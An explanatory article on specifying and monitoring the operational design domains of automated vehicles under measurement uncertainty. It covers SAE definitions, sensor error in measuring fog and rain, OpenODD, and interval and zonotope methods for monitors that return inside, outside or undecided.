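# Specifying operating conditions that are only partially known or measurable

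## What is an operational design domain?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which developers designed an automated system. Engineers use the term mainly for self-driving vehicles, but also for ships, trains and farm robots. A robot taxi's ODD might be certain city streets, by day or night, in any weather short of heavy rain. Outside those conditions, the developer does not promise that the system will work, and the vehicle has to stop or a person has to drive.

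SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering association's vocabulary for driving automation, defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. Standards bodies and the European Commission have repeated this definition almost word for word. One of the document's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts along a set route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. The association issued a new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), in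 September 2026, but the wording quoted here is from the 2021 edition.

The same document sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, a human drives with help from the system. At Levels 3 and 4, the system does all of the driving inside its operational design domain. A Level 5 system would have no operational design domain, because it could drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could. SAE International counts a feature's domain as one domain no matter how many conditions it contains, and the feature works as designed only when all of those conditions hold.

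Some conditions, such as location, are easier to check than others, such as weather. A vehicle with a good map and a position fix can determine whether it is inside the military base. But suppose developers design a driverless shuttle for visibility of at least 100 m. The shuttle would face a common difficulty because it has no direct access to the visibility, only to a sensor's measurement of it.

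### What people confuse it with

An operational design domain (ODD) is a subset of the conditions that vehicles can meet. It is specific to one system, so changing the sensors changes the ODD. Engineers often confuse it with the whole range of conditions. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributes part of the confusion to the lack of a settled name for that wider range, and calls it the operational domain. It covers terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic, whether or not a given vehicle can cope with them. Shakeri objects to standards, such as ISO 34503, that offer an "ODD taxonomy", because their lists of road types and weather classify the world and do not determine any particular vehicle's ODD. For the invented shuttle, fog with 30 m of visibility is in the operational domain but outside the ODD.

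Shakeri calls the conditions present now the current operational domain. It is a single point in the wider range, made up of the road, rainfall, visibility and so on at this moment. When fog comes in, the operational design domain doesn't change, but the shuttle is now outside it. Conditions a little way ahead can differ from those at the vehicle, so the model has a separate term, the local operational domain, for the values at any chosen time and place. For example, a shuttle in clear air with a fog bank 200 m down the road is inside its operational design domain now but will soon be outside it.

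The most important confusion for safety is between the operational design domain and what the system can handle. The domain is a written decision, and the machine's actual capability may be broader or narrower. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set the domain for business reasons, such as revenue potential or its strategy for managing risk, so the shuttle might be safe at 80 m. It might also be unsafe at 120 m, even while obeying its limit exactly, because of a weakness that testing missed. Shakeri's definition, a subset in which the system is "designed and engineered to operate safely", makes this easy to overlook, because designing a system to be safe doesn't guarantee that it is.

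### From a sentence to a test

An attribute is one named feature of the conditions, such as visibility, rain rate or road type. A limit is the value of an attribute at which the operational design domain ends; the shuttle's visibility limit is 100 m. Expressing a written description as attributes and limits can let a computer evaluate it. Shakeri shows how with a deliberately small example, in which a system may operate on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h.

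The first step is to list the attributes and the values each can take. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural. The presence of a pedestrian is true or false. Speed is a real number. The second step turns each part of the sentence into a statement, which consists of an attribute, a comparison sign and a value:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The specification joins the statements with "and":

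Spec = S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃

Shakeri's grammar also allows "not", which a writer can combine with "and" to express "or" and simple conditions. For example, "If it is raining, keep below 40 km/h" becomes "not (raining and not below 40 km/h)".

The operational domain, in this notation, is the set of all combinations of values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

where Dᵢ is the set of values open to attribute i. With road type and pedestrians alone there are three times two, or six, combinations, and only one of them, a motorway without pedestrians, satisfies the first two statements. Once speed comes in, the combinations are infinite in number and nobody could list them, while the specification is still three lines long. The operational design domain is then the set of all combinations for which the specification comes out true.

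To run the test, the computer takes the value of each attribute at the present time and place and substitutes it into the statements. On a motorway with no pedestrian, at 52 km/h, all three are true and the vehicle is inside. At 64 km/h the third is false, and that makes the whole specification false, however comfortably the other two hold. In symbols, with COD for the current operational domain:

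COD ∈ ODD ⇔ Spec(COD) = true

The shuttle can bring its speed back within the limit by braking, but it has no control over the fog.

Even in this toy example, formalizing the English sentence requires choices that are easy to miss. "Up to 60 km/h" would ordinarily include 60, but Shakeri's formal version uses a "less than" sign, which excludes it. A vehicle set to cruise at exactly 60 would therefore be outside its domain whenever it was at cruising speed.

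Shakeri adopts what the paper calls a permissive assumption, under which any attribute that the specification does not mention may take any value. For example, a specification with no statement about road type allows all road types. The same rule applies to smoke, the paper's example of an attribute that a vehicle may be unable to measure. If a developer never thought of smoke, the specification permits driving through any amount of it. Shakeri allows that stricter rules are possible and leaves them to specification languages. The permissive rule makes specifications easier to write, but it seems a poor default for a system whose safety depends on the specification.

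It can also be unclear how long a condition must fail before a vehicle has left its domain. The formal test applies at each instant, so a condition that fails for half a second puts the vehicle outside its domain for half a second. SAE International is less strict, and a brief change, such as a burst of bad weather, does not necessarily take the vehicle out of its domain. Its example is a highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by using its map, its other sensors and the vehicle in front. When they later fade for longer, it asks the human to take over. The example does not specify how long is too long. Shakeri leaves such time intervals to future work, and until a specification includes them, the two approaches will sometimes differ on whether a vehicle has left its domain.

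### Who checks, and who takes over

A monitor is the component that checks during operation whether the stated conditions hold. SAE International uses the word more broadly, to include a human driver watching the road. Level 3 and Level 4 features are supposed to monitor their own domain limits and prevent operation outside them.

A monitor can raise a false alarm, reporting a violation when the operating conditions hold, or miss a real violation. A false alarm would leave the shuttle's passengers sitting at the roadside in adequate visibility, while a miss would let the shuttle carry them through fog in which the developers ruled out operation. Some monitors can also return "undecided" when the readings are consistent with both "inside" and "outside".

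A sound monitor never misses a violation as long as its assumptions are true. A typical assumption is an error bound, the largest difference that the designers assume between a reading and the true value. If the real error is larger, a sound monitor can miss a violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that constantly reports a violation never misses one. Designers more often add a guard band, a margin between the stated limit and the reading at which the system acts, and accept some extra false alarms in return for fewer misses. Where the assumptions come from another company's component, they may take the form of a contract, a promise that the component will deliver a guarantee whenever stated assumptions hold. A sensor maker might promise a certain accuracy provided that the lens is clean.

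The response to an alarm depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, a person takes over, who need not watch the road but must remain ready to respond. When the vehicle leaves its domain, or a failure stops the system from driving reliably, the system issues a request to intervene. It can keep driving for at least several seconds while the person resumes control, a transfer called the handover. Some Level 3 features can also stop the vehicle by themselves in favourable places, such as beside a clear hard shoulder, but they cannot guarantee this throughout their domain. If the person never responds, a separate function of the vehicle may bring it to a controlled stop in its path.

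At Level 4, the system must deal with the situation itself. A passenger may choose to drive if the vehicle allows it, but safety cannot depend on that. SAE International's 2026 edition summarizes Level 4 as "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The fallback is the system's own response when it can neither continue normally nor hand over. The 2021 edition also uses "fallback" for the human's response, which makes it harder to distinguish Level 3 from Level 4.

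A fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. SAE International calls this a minimal risk condition, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes as, roughly, where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The summary of *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a paper from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, uses the term "mitigation risk condition", in which the vehicle is expected to stop fully with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. The right kind of stop depends on the place and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, a vehicle on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and slow gently, while a low-speed urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar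 (a laser distance sensor) might stop at once.

SAE International also allows a system to operate temporarily outside its domain while it performs the fallback. This is necessary because leaving the domain is one of the events that trigger a fallback. When a system does this, the manoeuvre that ends the trip has to work in conditions that the developers excluded from normal driving.

### A reading of 110 metres

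The invented shuttle is a Level 4 vehicle with nobody on board who could drive. Its specification includes the statement "visibility ≥ 100 m". Its sensor now reads 110 m, and the statement evaluates to true for that reading.

Shakeri defines monitoring in terms of the conditions as the vehicle's sensors measure them, so in practice sensor readings replace the true values that the formal test is about. This substitution is the weak step because a reading can differ from the true value. The paper acknowledges that measurement methods will have to address error but does not specify how.

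Random noise makes successive sensor readings scatter around a central value even when the fog has not changed. Averaging many readings reduces the effect of noise, provided that the errors are independent. Constant bias shifts every reading by the same amount in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce it. If a badly calibrated sensor adds 15 m to every reading, the average of a thousand readings will still include that 15 m. The sensor's output may be steady, which makes the error harder to suspect.

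Uncertainty about the conditions also has different sources. Visibility along the route changes from minute to minute as fog drifts, and past records can show how often it falls below 100 m. Engineers call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and testing cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about things that may be fixed, such as how the sensor behaves in sleet, which a week of testing might settle.

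The two distinctions are independent, and people most easily confuse them when a sensor has an unknown bias. A single sensor's bias is a fixed number, so the uncertainty about it is lack of knowledge, although it is easily mistaken for more noise because it is a measurement error. Across a fleet of a thousand shuttles, the bias may well differ from unit to unit, and chance variation then describes the fleet, but the passengers in any one shuttle still depend on a single sensor with a fixed bias.

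The shuttle is moving with a visibility reading of 110 m, which is 10 m above its limit. If the true visibility is 105 m, stopping would be unnecessary. If it is 95 m, the shuttle is already outside its operational design domain and its monitor has failed to detect this. The reading fits either case until someone specifies how large the sensor's errors can be and what form they take. Even a perfect reading would not show whether 100 m was the right limit.

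## Which parts of the operating conditions can be unknown?

The shuttle's reading of 110 m didn't settle what the true visibility was or whether 100 m was the right limit. Three other gaps are common. The sensor may measure only a proxy for the quantity that matters. The vehicle may have no sensor for a condition, or the developers may never have thought to list it. A more accurate visibility sensor would reduce the uncertainty about the true visibility, but not the other four gaps.

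### Measuring fog and rain

BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), also called PAS 1883, is a list of attributes and units from which developers can build an operational design domain. Its weather classes are:

| Attribute | Quantity | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | mm/h | light, below 2.5; moderate, 2.5 to 7.6; heavy, 7.6 to 50; violent, 50 to 100; cloudburst, above 100 |
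| Snow | visibility in km | light, above 1; moderate, 0.5 to 1; heavy, below 0.5 |
| Fog | optical range in m | none |

The rain classes are optional, and developers may choose others. For snow, BSI relies on visibility as a person would judge it, because meaningful snowfall rates are hard to define and measure. For fog, it suggests the meteorological optical range, which is the length of air that cuts a beam from a specified lamp to 5% of its original strength. Fog removes the same fraction of the light in every metre, so the fraction left after d metres is e^(−σd), where σ expresses how thick the fog is. Setting that fraction to 0.05 gives the optical range V:

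V = ln 20 / σ ≈ 3 / σ

An optical range of 100 m therefore corresponds to a σ of 0.03 per metre.

Weather stations measure optical range mainly with transmissometers and forward-scatter meters. A transmissometer shines a beam across a known gap and measures how much light arrives. A forward-scatter meter measures the light that droplets deflect out of a beam in a small volume of air. With a gap of 30 m, a transmissometer receives 44% of its light when the optical range is 110 m and 41% when it is 100 m. If dirt on the glass absorbs 3% of the light, a true range of 110 m reads as 106 m and a true range of 1,100 m reads as about 800 m, so the same dirt causes a much larger error at longer range. Dirt makes a transmissometer report thicker fog than there is, which is an error on the safe side. On a forward-scatter meter, dirt blocks some of the deflected light, so the fog appears thinner than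 it is.

The World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments gives the achievable uncertainty of optical range as 20 m or 20%, whichever is larger. If the shuttle's sensor were as accurate as a weather station's, its reading of 110 m would be consistent with an optical range of 88 to 132 m. The sensor is unlikely to be that accurate, because a vehicle has no 30 m gap to shine a beam across and has to infer the optical range from fading contrast in camera images or from the light that fog reflects back to a lidar.

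A common type of rain gauge cannot measure light or moderate rain over a single minute. It collects water in a small bucket that tips when it holds, for example, 0.2 mm of rainfall. One tip in a minute amounts to 12 mm/h, which is heavy rain, and no tips amount to no rain. In steady rain of 2.5 mm/h, the bucket tips about once every five minutes. For rain intensities up to 100 mm/h, the same guide gives an achievable field uncertainty of 5 mm/h, about the width of BSI's moderate class. Many cars carry a rain sensor behind the windscreen that shines infrared light into the glass and measures how much reflects back. Less light reflects back when the outside is wet, because the water lets some of it escape. The sensor works well enough for the wipers, but its signal also depends on the car's speed and the state of the glass, so converting it to mm/h adds further error.

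### The gauge and the road

An accurate measurement can still describe the wrong place or period. BSI requires anyone who specifies a rain intensity to state the time and area over which it applies, such as one minute at a rain gauge or one pixel of a weather radar image. Without this, a number in mm/h is ambiguous. If it rains at 60 mm/h for one minute and then stays dry for nine, the average over the first minute is 60 mm/h, or violent rain, while the ten-minute average is 6 mm/h, or moderate rain. A shuttle with a limit of 10 mm/h would be outside its domain by the first average and inside it by the second.

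Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, and BSI warns that the rain at a vehicle's position may be much heavier than the headline value. BSI asks for only one number for rain, whereas for wind it asks for both an average over several minutes and a gust, which is the highest three-second average. A developer who cares about short bursts of rain therefore has to add a separate limit for them.

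Putting the sensor on the vehicle solves only part of the problem, because the sensor doesn't measure conditions on the road ahead. At 50 km/h, the shuttle covers about 830 m in a minute, so a one-minute average describes the last 830 m of road. A shorter average is more current but noisier. For fog, the lack of measurements ahead matters most at the edge of a bank, where the sensor can correctly measure clear air just before the shuttle enters the fog.

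### Quantities that stand in for others

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. For a vehicle that relies on lidar or radar, visibility is a proxy. BSI points out that visibility relates to human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. The effect of fog or smoke on other sensors depends on the wavelength they use and on the size and composition of the particles. The shuttle's 100 m limit might therefore be a rather poor measure of what its lidar can detect, even if it describes a passenger's view fairly well.

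Rain rate has the same weakness as a proxy for radar performance, according to *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024), a discussion paper from the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's weather service and measurement institute. Rain rate depends on the volume of the drops and how fast they fall. Radar signal loss also depends on drop size, but in a different and highly non-linear way, so two showers with the same rain rate can weaken a beam by different amounts. The two organisations used drop sizes recorded around the United Kingdom to calculate the loss for a 77 GHz radar, a type common in cars, and found that it varied very widely at the same rain rate.

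These losses were calculated for idealized round drops, and the spread matters mainly near the edge of what the radar can handle. The location of the test site also affected the results. None of the points from Cardington, a flat site in England, lay above the standard curve that engineers use to convert rain rate to signal loss. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory suspect this is because Cardington never gets the kind of rain that forms over mountains. A rain limit that developers derived from tests there might be wrong in the hills, even with a perfect rain gauge on board.

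Airports have used a proxy successfully for decades. Runway visual range is the distance over which a pilot on the runway's centre line can see its markings or lights. Airports estimate it from beside the runway rather than measuring it directly from the cockpit. Instruments measure how much light the air removes, and a computer combines this with the brightness of the background and of the runway lights. The same fog gives a longer range at night, when the lights stand out. Large airports measure at up to three points along the runway because fog is often patchy. Crews compare the range with a published minimum, typically 550 m for the basic category of instrument landing and 300 m for the next.

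The proxy is imperfect, because a pilot on approach looks down through fog that may be thicker or thinner than the fog at instrument height. But its definition specifies who is looking, at what and from where, which definitions of "visibility" for road vehicles usually don't. A closer equivalent for the shuttle would be the distance at which its lidar detects a pedestrian in dark clothes, although that would be harder to measure in service.

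### Conditions that no sensor on board observes

CEDR (2022), the association of European road authorities, lists four things that an automated vehicle's sensors cannot detect directly: fog beyond the line of sight, an incident blocking a lane beyond the line of sight, planned road works, and black ice on freezing pavement. The first two are undetectable because they are too far away. The sensors will eventually detect the fog, but perhaps too late for the vehicle to stop comfortably. Black ice is harder to detect because the sensors can miss it even while the vehicle is driving on it. A thermometer can show that ice is possible, but grip becomes apparent only when a tyre brakes, steers or slips.

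CEDR proposes that the road operator supply the missing information. In its project *Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving*, researchers studied what road authorities should tell connected and automated vehicles. They gave high priority to 40 attributes, 16 of them weather and other ambient conditions, and checked these priorities with vehicle manufacturers and road authorities. They concluded that the data would need more accurate locations and faster updates than today's. For example, a ten-minute-old report of ice somewhere on a 5 km stretch is a measurement with a large error in both time and place.

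The standards are less clear about who has to provide such information. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), does not cover the monitoring of attributes. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory say that one of its aims is to include only attributes that can be measured where and when the vehicle operates, but add that "estimated" would be a better word. For example, if black ice were left out of the specification because the vehicle cannot measure it, the road would still be slippery.

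An operating condition can go unobserved, as it did when an ATR 72 airliner crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, killing all 68 people on board. The aircraft had been circling in freezing drizzle, which is made of supercooled large drops that stay liquid below freezing point until they hit something. These drops can flow back along the wing before they freeze, forming ice behind the strips of wing that the crew can de-ice. Certification at the time covered clouds with typical droplets of up to about 50 micrometres, which are smaller than drizzle drops. The aircraft had no instrument to measure the larger drops.

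In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration instead gave pilots of similar aircraft visual cues, such as ice on parts of the airframe where it does not normally form, and told them to leave the area when they saw these cues. The rule was workable even though nobody on board could measure the condition, but the cues appear only after the aircraft has begun to collect ice in it. Since a rule change in 2014, US certification has covered freezing drizzle and freezing rain for many aeroplanes. Manufacturers may still choose to certify an aircraft only for detecting these conditions and escaping from them.

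### Limits that are estimates

Developers usually derive a limit, such as the shuttle's 100 m, from a finite number of tests. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory observe that discussions of leaving the domain mostly concern whether a vehicle will cross a precisely known limit, and much less often whether the limit itself is right. They compare being unsure of the limit to driving where speed-limit signs are missing, when a better speedometer would not help the driver stay within the law.

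A small calculation shows how much this matters. If the error in the reading and the error in the limit are independent, with typical sizes s₁ and s₂, the typical error in the distance between them is:

s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

Suppose that the shuttle's readings are typically off by 10 m and the limit by 30 m. The combined error is about 32 m. Halving the sensor's error reduces it only to 30 m, while halving the error in the limit reduces it to 18 m. Money for a better sensor would be largely wasted until the developers had done more testing. A specification should therefore give an uncertainty for the limit as well as for the reading.

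More testing may not produce a single sharp weather limit. On 20 October 2022, researchers at Cardington aimed lidar at three identical targets, 16, 53 and 69 m away, through a downpour, then moderate rain, then overnight fog. At the same moment, the weather could strengthen the reflection from one target, weaken it from another and leave the third unchanged. Condensation on the sensor or target and small differences in viewing angle appear to matter. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory conclude that even a comprehensive description of the weather may not determine how well a sensor performs. The results come from one notable day at one site, so they show that such differences occur but not how often. They suggest that part of the uncertainty in a weather limit comes from the choice of attributes, and that repeating the tests will not remove it.

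### Attributes that nobody listed

According to a 2022 draft of ISO's standard, no practical definition will cover every attribute or event that a vehicle may meet. Similarly, the large drops at Roselawn were outside the certification envelope, and a road vehicle can be unprepared for a flooded road or glare in a camera. BSI's taxonomy mentions freezing rain and hail only in a note, among additional conditions that developers may take into account.

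*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski et al., 2020) explains why the list can never be complete. Public traffic is an open world, in which almost anything can happen. An operational design domain replaces it with a closed world that contains only what the developers assumed. A smaller domain carries less risk because it needs fewer assumptions, but any of them may still be false. A larger domain brings so many combinations of conditions that the specification and the tests are likely to miss some. The only alternative the paper sees is an extremely cautious vehicle, which would be of little use as transport. It concludes that the vehicle must judge how close it is to its limits and how likely it is to cross them.

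The argument is conceptual, with an example traffic scene and no experiment, but its premise is hard to dispute. Its conclusion fits uncertain limits better than missing attributes. A shuttle can keep a 50 m margin from its visibility limit in case the limit is wrong, but it cannot do the same for smoke if nobody specified a smoke limit. The proposal that the vehicle also track its own abilities is more useful for missing attributes. A vehicle that detects it can no longer see behind it can avoid changing lanes, whether the cause is smoke, mud or a broken cable.

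There is substantial research on uncertain operating conditions, but it covers some kinds of uncertainty more than others. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 186 studies of machines in which software controls physical processes. It found uncertainty about the operating context, which includes whether a system is still in the conditions its designers expected, in 45 studies (24.2%). Uncertainty in the surroundings themselves, such as weather or traffic, appeared in 53 (28.5%), and uncertainty in what the system observes appeared in 22 (11.8%). A study could count in more than one group. These are shares of papers, not of accidents, and the low figure for observation may partly reflect the search, which favoured software-engineering journals and conferences over those where sensor specialists publish.

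A specification language can at least define how to treat attributes that a specification omits. One option is Shakeri's rule, under which an omitted attribute may take any value. ASAM, which writes standards for automotive development tools, proposed two modes in its concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable language for operational design domains. In restrictive mode, anything the specification does not mention is outside the domain. In permissive mode, anything in the underlying list of attributes is inside unless the specification excludes it. If somebody later adds cloudbursts to that list, an existing permissive specification will include them in the domain, even though nobody has decided that the vehicle can handle them.

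ASAM recommends the restrictive mode as the general setting. This mode makes the developer responsible for every condition the specification allows, but it does not help the vehicle notice a condition for which it has no attribute or sensor. The shuttle could therefore still drive into smoke that its specification forbids.

### Recording uncertainty in OpenODD

ASAM's concept paper also sets two requirements for uncertainty that seem to conflict. The language has to classify every uncertain or fuzzy situation as "inside" or "outside", but it should also support optional qualifiers for uncertainty, probability and risk. The two requirements are compatible if the limit stays sharp and the qualifiers describe what people know about whether it is met. For example, "visibility ≥ 100 m" is either true or false of the real fog, even when nobody can tell which. But a program that may answer only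 "inside" or "outside" can't return "undecided", so somebody has to decide in advance how to treat doubtful readings.

In the concept, the basic statement for a measured attribute has fields for its type, unit, range and default value. ASAM treated uncertainty and probability as extensions outside the core language. It released version 1.0.0 of the standard in April 2025, and ASAM (2025) describes it as a data model with rules for including and excluding conditions, which developers can write in spreadsheets or other common formats. The description does not mention measurement uncertainty, although the Met Office and the company that runs the National Physical Laboratory helped write the standard. Developers who want to give an error bound with a limit may need to define their own attribute for it, which the concept allows.

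Building the margin into the number is easier, but it hides the margin from readers. One of the concept paper's examples requires a vehicle to stay below 95% of the speed limit, without explaining whether the other 5% allows for speedometer error or something else. The shuttle's developers could similarly write "visibility ≥ 120 m" to allow for an error of 20 m. A second team might then mistake 120 m for the real limit and add another 20 m for the same error. If the operator later fitted a more accurate sensor, readers of the specification wouldn't know how far they could safely lower the limit.

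## What do intervals and sets of possible values establish?

Recording the real limit and the error bound separately avoids this confusion, and it lets a monitor work out how much a reading shows. If a sensor reads m and its error bound is e, the true value x satisfies:

m − e ≤ x ≤ m + e

With an error bound of 15 m, the shuttle's reading of 110 m means that the visibility is in the interval from 95 to 125 m.

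### Inside, outside or undecided

The monitor compares the whole interval with the limit L. For a condition of the form "at least L", there are three verdicts:

- inside, if m − e ≥ L, because even the lowest possible value meets the limit
- outside, if m + e < L, because even the highest possible value fails it
- undecided, in all other cases

For the shuttle, readings of 115 m or more give "inside" and readings below 85 m give "outside". Readings from 85 m up to 115 m are undecided, including the reading of 110 m. One sixth of the interval for the 110 m reading lies below the limit, but that does not mean there is a one in six chance of a violation, because an error bound gives only the largest error and not how common each error is.

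The limit can also be an interval. If testing has narrowed the shuttle's safe limit only to between 90 and 110 m, "inside" requires a reading of at least 125 m and "outside" a reading below 75 m. The undecided range grows from 30 m to 50 m. For an attribute with no sensor, the interval is the attribute's entire range, so a limit within that range always gives "undecided".

*A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2022) defines two properties that a good monitor with three verdicts should have. The monitor is sound if its definite verdicts are correct for every possible course of events that fits the readings. It is conclusive if it returns "undecided" only when the readings fit both definite verdicts. Soundness protects passengers only if the vehicle doesn't treat "undecided" as "inside" the operating conditions.

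Some specification languages need a yes or no even when the interval includes the limit. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) extends RLola, a monitoring language that requires the writer to state what fraction of the interval must lie beyond the limit before the monitor raises an alarm. The paper's factory robot example uses 1%. With the same setting, the shuttle's reading of 110 m would raise an alarm, since 17% of the interval is below 100 m. A reading of 114.8 m would not, because only 0.7% of the interval is below the limit, although the true visibility might be 99.8 m. Setting the fraction to zero would remove such misses, but the monitor would then raise an alarm for almost every undecided reading.

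### Limits on combinations

With several attributes, the separate intervals form a box, which for two attributes is a rectangle:

B = [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] × … × [lₙ, uₙ]

The same verdicts apply to combinations of values. Let D be the operational design domain and P the set of all combinations of values that fit the current readings. The verdict is "inside" if P lies entirely within D, "outside" if P and D do not overlap, and "undecided" otherwise.

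Shakeri's motorway example joins one statement per attribute with "and", so its domain is a box containing every combination of the permitted values, including the combination of all the worst ones. Suppose the shuttle copes with moderate rain by day and with dry nights, but not with moderate rain at night, when the wet road reflects headlights into its cameras. A specification that allows rain up to 7.6 mm/h and operation at any hour permits moderate rain at night, even though each limit is right by itself. The developers can exclude this combination by adding "not (night and rain ≥ 2.5 mm/h)".

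Developers may not know which combinations of in-range values to exclude. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the ranges of attributes from the relations between attributes, and consider many of these relations almost impossible to define in advance. They also point out that one otherwise detailed framework for describing domains cannot express limits on combinations. Such limits arise in practice. For example, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) lists a refined boundary that combines a sun angle above 0.19, a vehicle speed above 56.64 and rain.

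Aviation has long used operating domains that separate ranges for each variable cannot fully describe. An aircraft's flight envelope specifies which combinations of altitude and speed are allowed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the envelope is an irregular hexagon. The part for take-off covers altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft and speeds up to 0.4 times the speed of sound, but it is a pentagon that fills only part of the rectangle formed by those ranges. Kaakai and colleagues call combinations of extreme values that fall outside the domain "infeasible corner cases", and a monitor that checked only the two ranges would accept them.

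A polytope can describe such shapes. It is a bounded region with flat sides, each of which comes from one linear inequality:

P = {x | Hx ≤ h}

Each row of the matrix H, with the matching entry of h, gives one side. The shuttle's developers might limit speed v to 50 km/h and rain r to 7.6 mm/h, and add the constraint v + 4r ≤ 55. The shuttle could then drive at up to 50 km/h in dry weather but only up to 35 km/h in rain of 5 mm/h. Statements about one attribute at a time could only approximate this sloping edge with a staircase of boxes.

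A polytope's flat sides can only approximate a curved limit, such as one that depends on braking distance, which grows roughly with the square of speed. A polytope is also convex, so it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. Christensen and colleagues warn that the smallest polytope around a set of acceptable conditions may therefore include conditions outside the true domain. If the shuttle passed its tests at 50 km/h in the dry and at 20 km/h in rain of 7 mm/h, that polytope would include 35 km/h in rain of 3.5 mm/h, which nobody had tested.

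### Zonotopes

Polytopes are a natural way to describe the domain, but using them to track which values the readings allow takes a lot of computation. Every new source of error enlarges the set P, and the computer has to add each possible error to each possible value. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) reports that this work can double with each added dimension for polytopes stored as inequalities. For zonotopes, it grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

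A zonotope is a symmetric polytope that the computer stores as a centre and a list of possible errors:

Z = {c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + ξᵣgᵣ | −1 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1}

The centre c holds the readings. Each vector gᵢ, called a generator, represents one source of error and specifies how far that source can shift each attribute. The unknown number ξᵢ, between −1 and 1, gives the share of that error actually present. A box is the special case in which each attribute has one generator that affects only that attribute.

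Checking a zonotope against a linear limit takes a single sum. For a weighted total ℓᵀx, such as v + 4r, the largest possible value is:

max ℓᵀx = ℓᵀc + |ℓᵀg₁| + |ℓᵀg₂| + … + |ℓᵀgᵣ|

*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) uses this formula to check whether a system can leave its safe region. Subtracting the same terms from ℓᵀc gives the smallest possible value. If the limit lies between the smallest and largest possible values, the verdict is "undecided".

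### Errors that two readings share

Zonotopes are most useful when one source of error affects several readings. Suppose the shuttle's specification also excludes any fall in visibility of more than 20 m within a minute, because a sudden fall suggests the edge of a fog bank. The sensor's reading drops by 27 m in a minute, from 132 m to 105 m, so the monitor ought to detect the violation.

If the monitor has only an error bound of ±15 m for each reading, the first visibility is between 117 and 147 m and the second between 90 and 120 m. The change could be anything from a 3 m rise (117 − 120 = −3) to a 57 m fall (147 − 90 = 57), so the verdict is "undecided".

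The extreme cases require the same sensor to read 15 m too high at first and 15 m too low a minute later, or the reverse. Much of a sensor's error does not behave like that. Suppose that 12 m of the 15 m is a common offset o, which is unknown but the same for both readings, and that only 3 m is noise, e₁ and e₂, which can differ between readings. The true values are then:

x₁ = 132 − o − e₁

x₂ = 105 − o − e₂

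x₁ − x₂ = 27 − e₁ + e₂

The offset cancels, so the visibility has fallen by 27 m plus or minus 6 m. The fall is between 21 and 33 m, which is certainly more than 20 m.

The possible values of the two readings form a zonotope with centre (132, 105) and generators (12, 12), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The fall is the first value minus the second, so ℓ = (1, −1), and the error in the fall is at most |12 − 12| + 3 + 3 = 6 m. Separate error bounds correspond to the generators (15, 0) and (0, 15), which give a maximum error of 30 m. Both descriptions allow an error of up to 15 m in each reading, but only the first records that up to 12 m of that error is common to both readings.

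Using separate intervals here causes a common error, known as the aliasing or dependency problem. Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate it with a quantity between 2 and 6. Subtracting the quantity from itself should give zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4 because it treats the two copies as unrelated.

When two readings share an offset, they can also prove together that a level was out of range. In their 2022 paper, Finkbeiner and colleagues consider a quantity that must stay between 2 and 5, and a sensor with an offset of up to 0.5 and noise of up to 0.5. They give readings of 5.7 and 2.6 as proof of a violation, but an offset of 0.3 with noise of 0.5 and then 0 would give true values of 4.9 and 2.3, both of which are allowed. A second reading of 1.5 would prove a violation. The first value can be within the range only if the offset is at least 0.2, and the second only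 if it is at most 0. The offset is the same for both readings, so at least one of the values was outside the range, although neither reading proves this alone.

The offset does not cancel when the shuttle compares a single reading with its 100 m limit. The second reading, 105 m, still means that visibility is somewhere from 90 to 120 m, so it does not establish whether visibility is above or below the limit.

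### What the guarantee depends on

If the error bound is correct, the set of possible values contains the true value, so the monitor never reports "inside" when the shuttle is outside. This also holds for several attributes and for sets of any shape, provided that each simplification removes no values from the set.

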